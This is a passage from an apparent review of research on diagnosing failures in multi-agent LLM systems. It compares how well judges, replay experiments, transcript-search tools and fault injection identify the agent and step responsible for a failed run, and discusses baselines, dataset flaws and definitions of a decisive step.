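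Their diagnostic system derives rules from an agent's tool descriptions, any company policy and the run. It then checks each step against the rules and gives the violations to a judge. For example, after an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, the system counted the options in the tool's response and found that the agent was wrong.

The table gives the system's best result in each column, sometimes from different settings:

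| Source of the runs | Median steps | Right step | Right cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| Cloud incident response | 3 | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| Other agent benchmarks | 10 | 61.5% | 59.3% |

The 82.5% is less impressive than it looks, because a random guess among three steps is right a third of the time. Each step also contained about eight smaller ones, so an engineer who was given the right step still had to search within it.

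In a third of the retail failures, the agent lacked information about what the customer wanted. The judge never identified this cause in the tests that Barke and colleagues broke down by category, even when it had the list of violations. It is harder to write a rule that detects when the agent failed to ask a necessary question than one that detects a wrong number of T-shirts.

The system could also mistake a symptom for the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the lead agent planned its work as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. The judge attributed the failure to a content filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

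### How much scores have improved

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a dataset of 220 failures with fuller records than Who&When. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *BLADE* (2026) report higher scores with methods that choose more carefully what the judge reads or uses:

| Source | Date | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
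| Zhang and colleagues | May 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | April 2026 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | August 2026 | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| *BLADE* | October 2026 | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The table is only a rough guide to progress because the collections of failures differ. In the tests for *BLADE*, a model simply given the whole record located 52.0% of the steps. The same method had sometimes done worse than guessing in 2025. Better models probably account for much of the improvement.

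Some high scores require little understanding. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro, an extension of the original dataset, contains cues that can give away the answer. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their collection of runs. They recommend subtracting the best such rule's score from a judge's. By this standard, the methods they tested did no better than the best simple rule on runs where the agent had given up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other collections.

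### Why the step is harder to name than the agent

An early mistake may have no visible effect until much later. If a lead agent misunderstands a question at the start, the next 20 steps can look competent even though they address the wrong problem. In Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One runs, the judge located 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those that occurred in the first third.

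Locating the step also depends on knowing what each agent had read. Who&When includes what agents wrote, but often omits the instructions and earlier messages they received. Chen and colleagues judged that these omissions made at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their own records, accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%, and accuracy in identifying the agent fell from 66% to 54%.

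In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs don't necessarily contain enough evidence. They add that logs in the same format may not mean the same thing. A "step" can be a single call to a model in one system and a whole stage of a troubleshooting guide in another.

People, too, find it harder to identify the step at fault than the agent at fault. In the first round of labelling, Chen and colleagues' experts scored 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement on the critical step as a kappa of 0.91 in customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 in programming runs averaging 120. When experts disagree this much, even a perfect judge couldn't match all their labels.

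Being off by a step or two may not matter much to an engineer. *DeFA* (2026) reports a test on Who&When in which a judge that read one step at a time named the exact step in 27% of cases and came within three steps in 61%. Narrowing the search to seven steps saves most of the reading in a 100-step run but very little in a ten-step run.

### Whether there is a single decisive step

Some disagreement about which step caused a failure comes from differing definitions. Suppose the shop had told its payments agent to check every order for an earlier refund, and the agent skipped the check. Zhang and colleagues would blame the lead agent's handoff, the first mistake whose correction would have prevented the double refunds. Chen and colleagues would blame the payments agent, because the handoff mistake was recoverable until that agent, which was responsible for catching it, skipped the check. A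 judge could therefore understand the failure perfectly and still be marked wrong under one of the definitions.

A different problem arises when a run contains two independent mistakes. Suppose the payments agent had also refunded $16 per order instead of $6. The task would still fail if only one mistake were corrected, so neither would be decisive. Zhang and colleagues' full definition allows later actions to be adjusted "to ensure correctness". But if this includes correcting unrelated mistakes, the first mistake is always decisive, however minor. Software engineers have the same difficulty identifying root causes.

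Naagarajan and Streif tested for decisive steps by replaying runs instead of asking people. Their agents served simulated airline and retail customers by changing a database. For each failure, the researchers looked for the first change after which the correct sequence of actions could no longer produce the right final database. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11%), including nearly 40% of the airline failures but about 2% of the retail ones.

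In the other failures, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human while success was still possible. The dataset labels the point where the agent gave up, but only by convention, since failure wasn't yet inevitable.

The 11% may not apply to better agents. The agents tested failed about 90% of their runs, and agents that give up less often may do more damage when they fail. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every failed run contains a fatal step. For the 66 failures that did have one, the accuracy of always naming the last step fell to near chance.

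### Questioning thousands of transcripts

Most of these datasets consist of runs that are known to have failed, but a company first has to find its own failed runs. Transluce's Docent and the transcript tools for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can help. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether an agent ever issued a refund without checking for an earlier one, and a language model looks for the answer in each transcript.

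A model reading the transcripts can detect that a check is missing, which a keyword search cannot. How much it misses depends on which model is used and whether the transcripts contain the evidence.

Naagarajan and Streif used Mistral-24B, a small open model, to judge whether each of their customer-service runs had succeeded. It classified 99% of them as failures. When they ranked the runs by the model's confidence, a failed run ranked as more suspicious than a successful one 43% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ranking them by number of steps instead gave 72%. They also cite a study in which none of 25 combinations of judge and prompting strategy exceeded 65% on a related test.

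Whether a run had succeeded was often unclear from the conversation, because success depended on the final state of the database. Successful and failed runs could both end with the same polite handoff to a human. A stronger model might do better, but checking the database would be more reliable.

Naagarajan and Streif's best single signal on these runs, at 79%, was how far the internal activity of the agent's model was from the average in successful runs. On the failures with no tool errors, its score fell to 62%. The signal can help detect a suspicious run, but it doesn't give a readable explanation of what went wrong.

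False alarms also become a problem when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs fail, and a monitor flags 60 of them along with 10% of the good runs. An engineer would have 1,050 runs to read, of which 990 would be fine. Naagarajan and Streif therefore suggest using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

### Changing one message and running the agent again

If an engineer can restore an agent's saved state, which production software seldom allows, she can also change one message before the run continues. In the refund example, she could put the exception back into the handoff and see whether the agents then refund the right orders.

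*AgenTracer* (2025) describes training a model to identify the decisive step in an AI agent's failure. To create training examples, the developers corrected steps in failed runs until the task succeeded, and inserted faults into successful runs. This gave them more than 2,000 examples in which an experiment, not only an expert's opinion, had identified that step.

Replay has helped AI judges only slightly. When Chen and colleagues let a judge rerun the system to check its guesses, average step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% when the judge had the correct answer to the original task, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it didn't. The judge mostly replayed single steps, so a more thorough search might help more.

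Some methods that sound experimental don't run any experiments. *DCFA*, for example, asks a model whether a later step would plausibly still have happened after a change. That may be a good way to choose an experiment, but the model's prediction can be wrong in the same way as its original diagnosis.

### What a replay can't settle

A replay may succeed by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of reruns from a certain point, and in 50% after the engineer corrects a message. With 20 reruns of each version, she would expect six successes without the correction and ten with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100 of each, she would expect 30 and 50, which is much more convincing. At 200 reruns per step, testing every step of a 20-step run would take 4,000 reruns.

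Randomness also makes the decisive step a matter of degree. Suppose the refund task has an 80% chance of success at the start, 55% after the handoff, 30% after the order search and zero after the payment. Failure becomes inevitable only at the payment, but the handoff and order search have already removed most of the chance of success. An engineer might reasonably want to fix any of the three steps.

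The outside world may have changed too. A web page that misled an agent in March may be gone in June. The engineer can give the agent a saved copy, but if her change leads it to search for something else, there may be no saved result to return. Someone may also have replaced the model since the original run.

A simulated world avoids some of these problems but can change the results. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model in the role of the customer, one text-based failure detector fell from 81% to 55% on their ranking measure, close to chance, even though the agents chose words by the same method in both tests. Replaying a conversation with a simulated customer may therefore reveal as much about the simulator as about the original failure.

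A fix that works every time may not identify the original mistake. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses by whether acting on them makes the failed run succeed, acknowledges that the best place to intervene may not be where the failure began. The shop could stop double refunds by adding a check to the payments tool, whatever had gone wrong in the handoff. That check might prevent a repeat better than a repair to the handoff would.

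### Injecting faults on purpose

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool for causing failures under controlled conditions, whereas replay starts from a failure that has already happened. A developer marks the places in an existing system where agents start work, exchange messages, and call tools or models. llmmas-otel records these as OpenTelemetry spans. On a second run, it can delay, drop or shorten a chosen message, make a tool time out, or return a malformed reply. It notes the fault on the affected span, so the developer can compare the two traces.

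The shop could use this to cut the words "except orders already refunded" from a handoff. If no agent flagged the omission, the shop would know it needed a check elsewhere. Querying the original trace could not confirm this prediction about future failures.

The tests published so far cover only delays. Seyedghorban and colleagues added a one-second pause to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, and ran it five times on each of 30 tasks. The average run took 48.1 seconds longer when the pause was in a call to a model and 59.2 seconds longer when it was in a message between agents. They interpret this as a small delay cascading through the system.

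Random variation is another plausible explanation. The medians were much lower, at 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs must have raised the averages. A pause doesn't change the words that agents exchange, and two normal runs of the same task can take very different amounts of time. Seyedghorban and colleagues don't report how much run times varied without a fault, so readers can't tell the two explanations apart. The tool also leaves developers to compare the traces themselves.

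### From short tests to large deployments

Most of the test runs are small. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses one subset with a median of two turns and an average of 2.6 agents per run. Barke and colleagues' Magentic-One runs average about 16,500 tokens. Anthropic's estimate for a week of engineering and research, 8.5 million tokens, is more than 500 times that. TRAIL's traces are much longer than these runs, but each covers one task with a beginning and an end.

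The tests also make diagnosis easier than it would be in real use. The agents are usually given a question with a known answer, and someone has already gathered the whole run into one file. An agent that manages a company's refunds for a year has no final answer to check. A mistake it makes in June may depend on a note it wrote in March, which a record of the June task might not include.

Other differences could favour a large company. It may see the same failure hundreds of times and find the pattern even if its judge is often wrong about individual runs, as happened with Magentic-One. It can also design its agents to record better evidence, such as by including a compulsory field for exceptions in every handoff.

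Companies will find this harder when their agents work with other companies' agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST was based on agents that shared a coordinator and a workspace, and describes further failures that arise only when agents serve different people and keep private information. If the shop's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, each company may have a complete record of its own side and still be unable to tell why the other's agent refused an offer.
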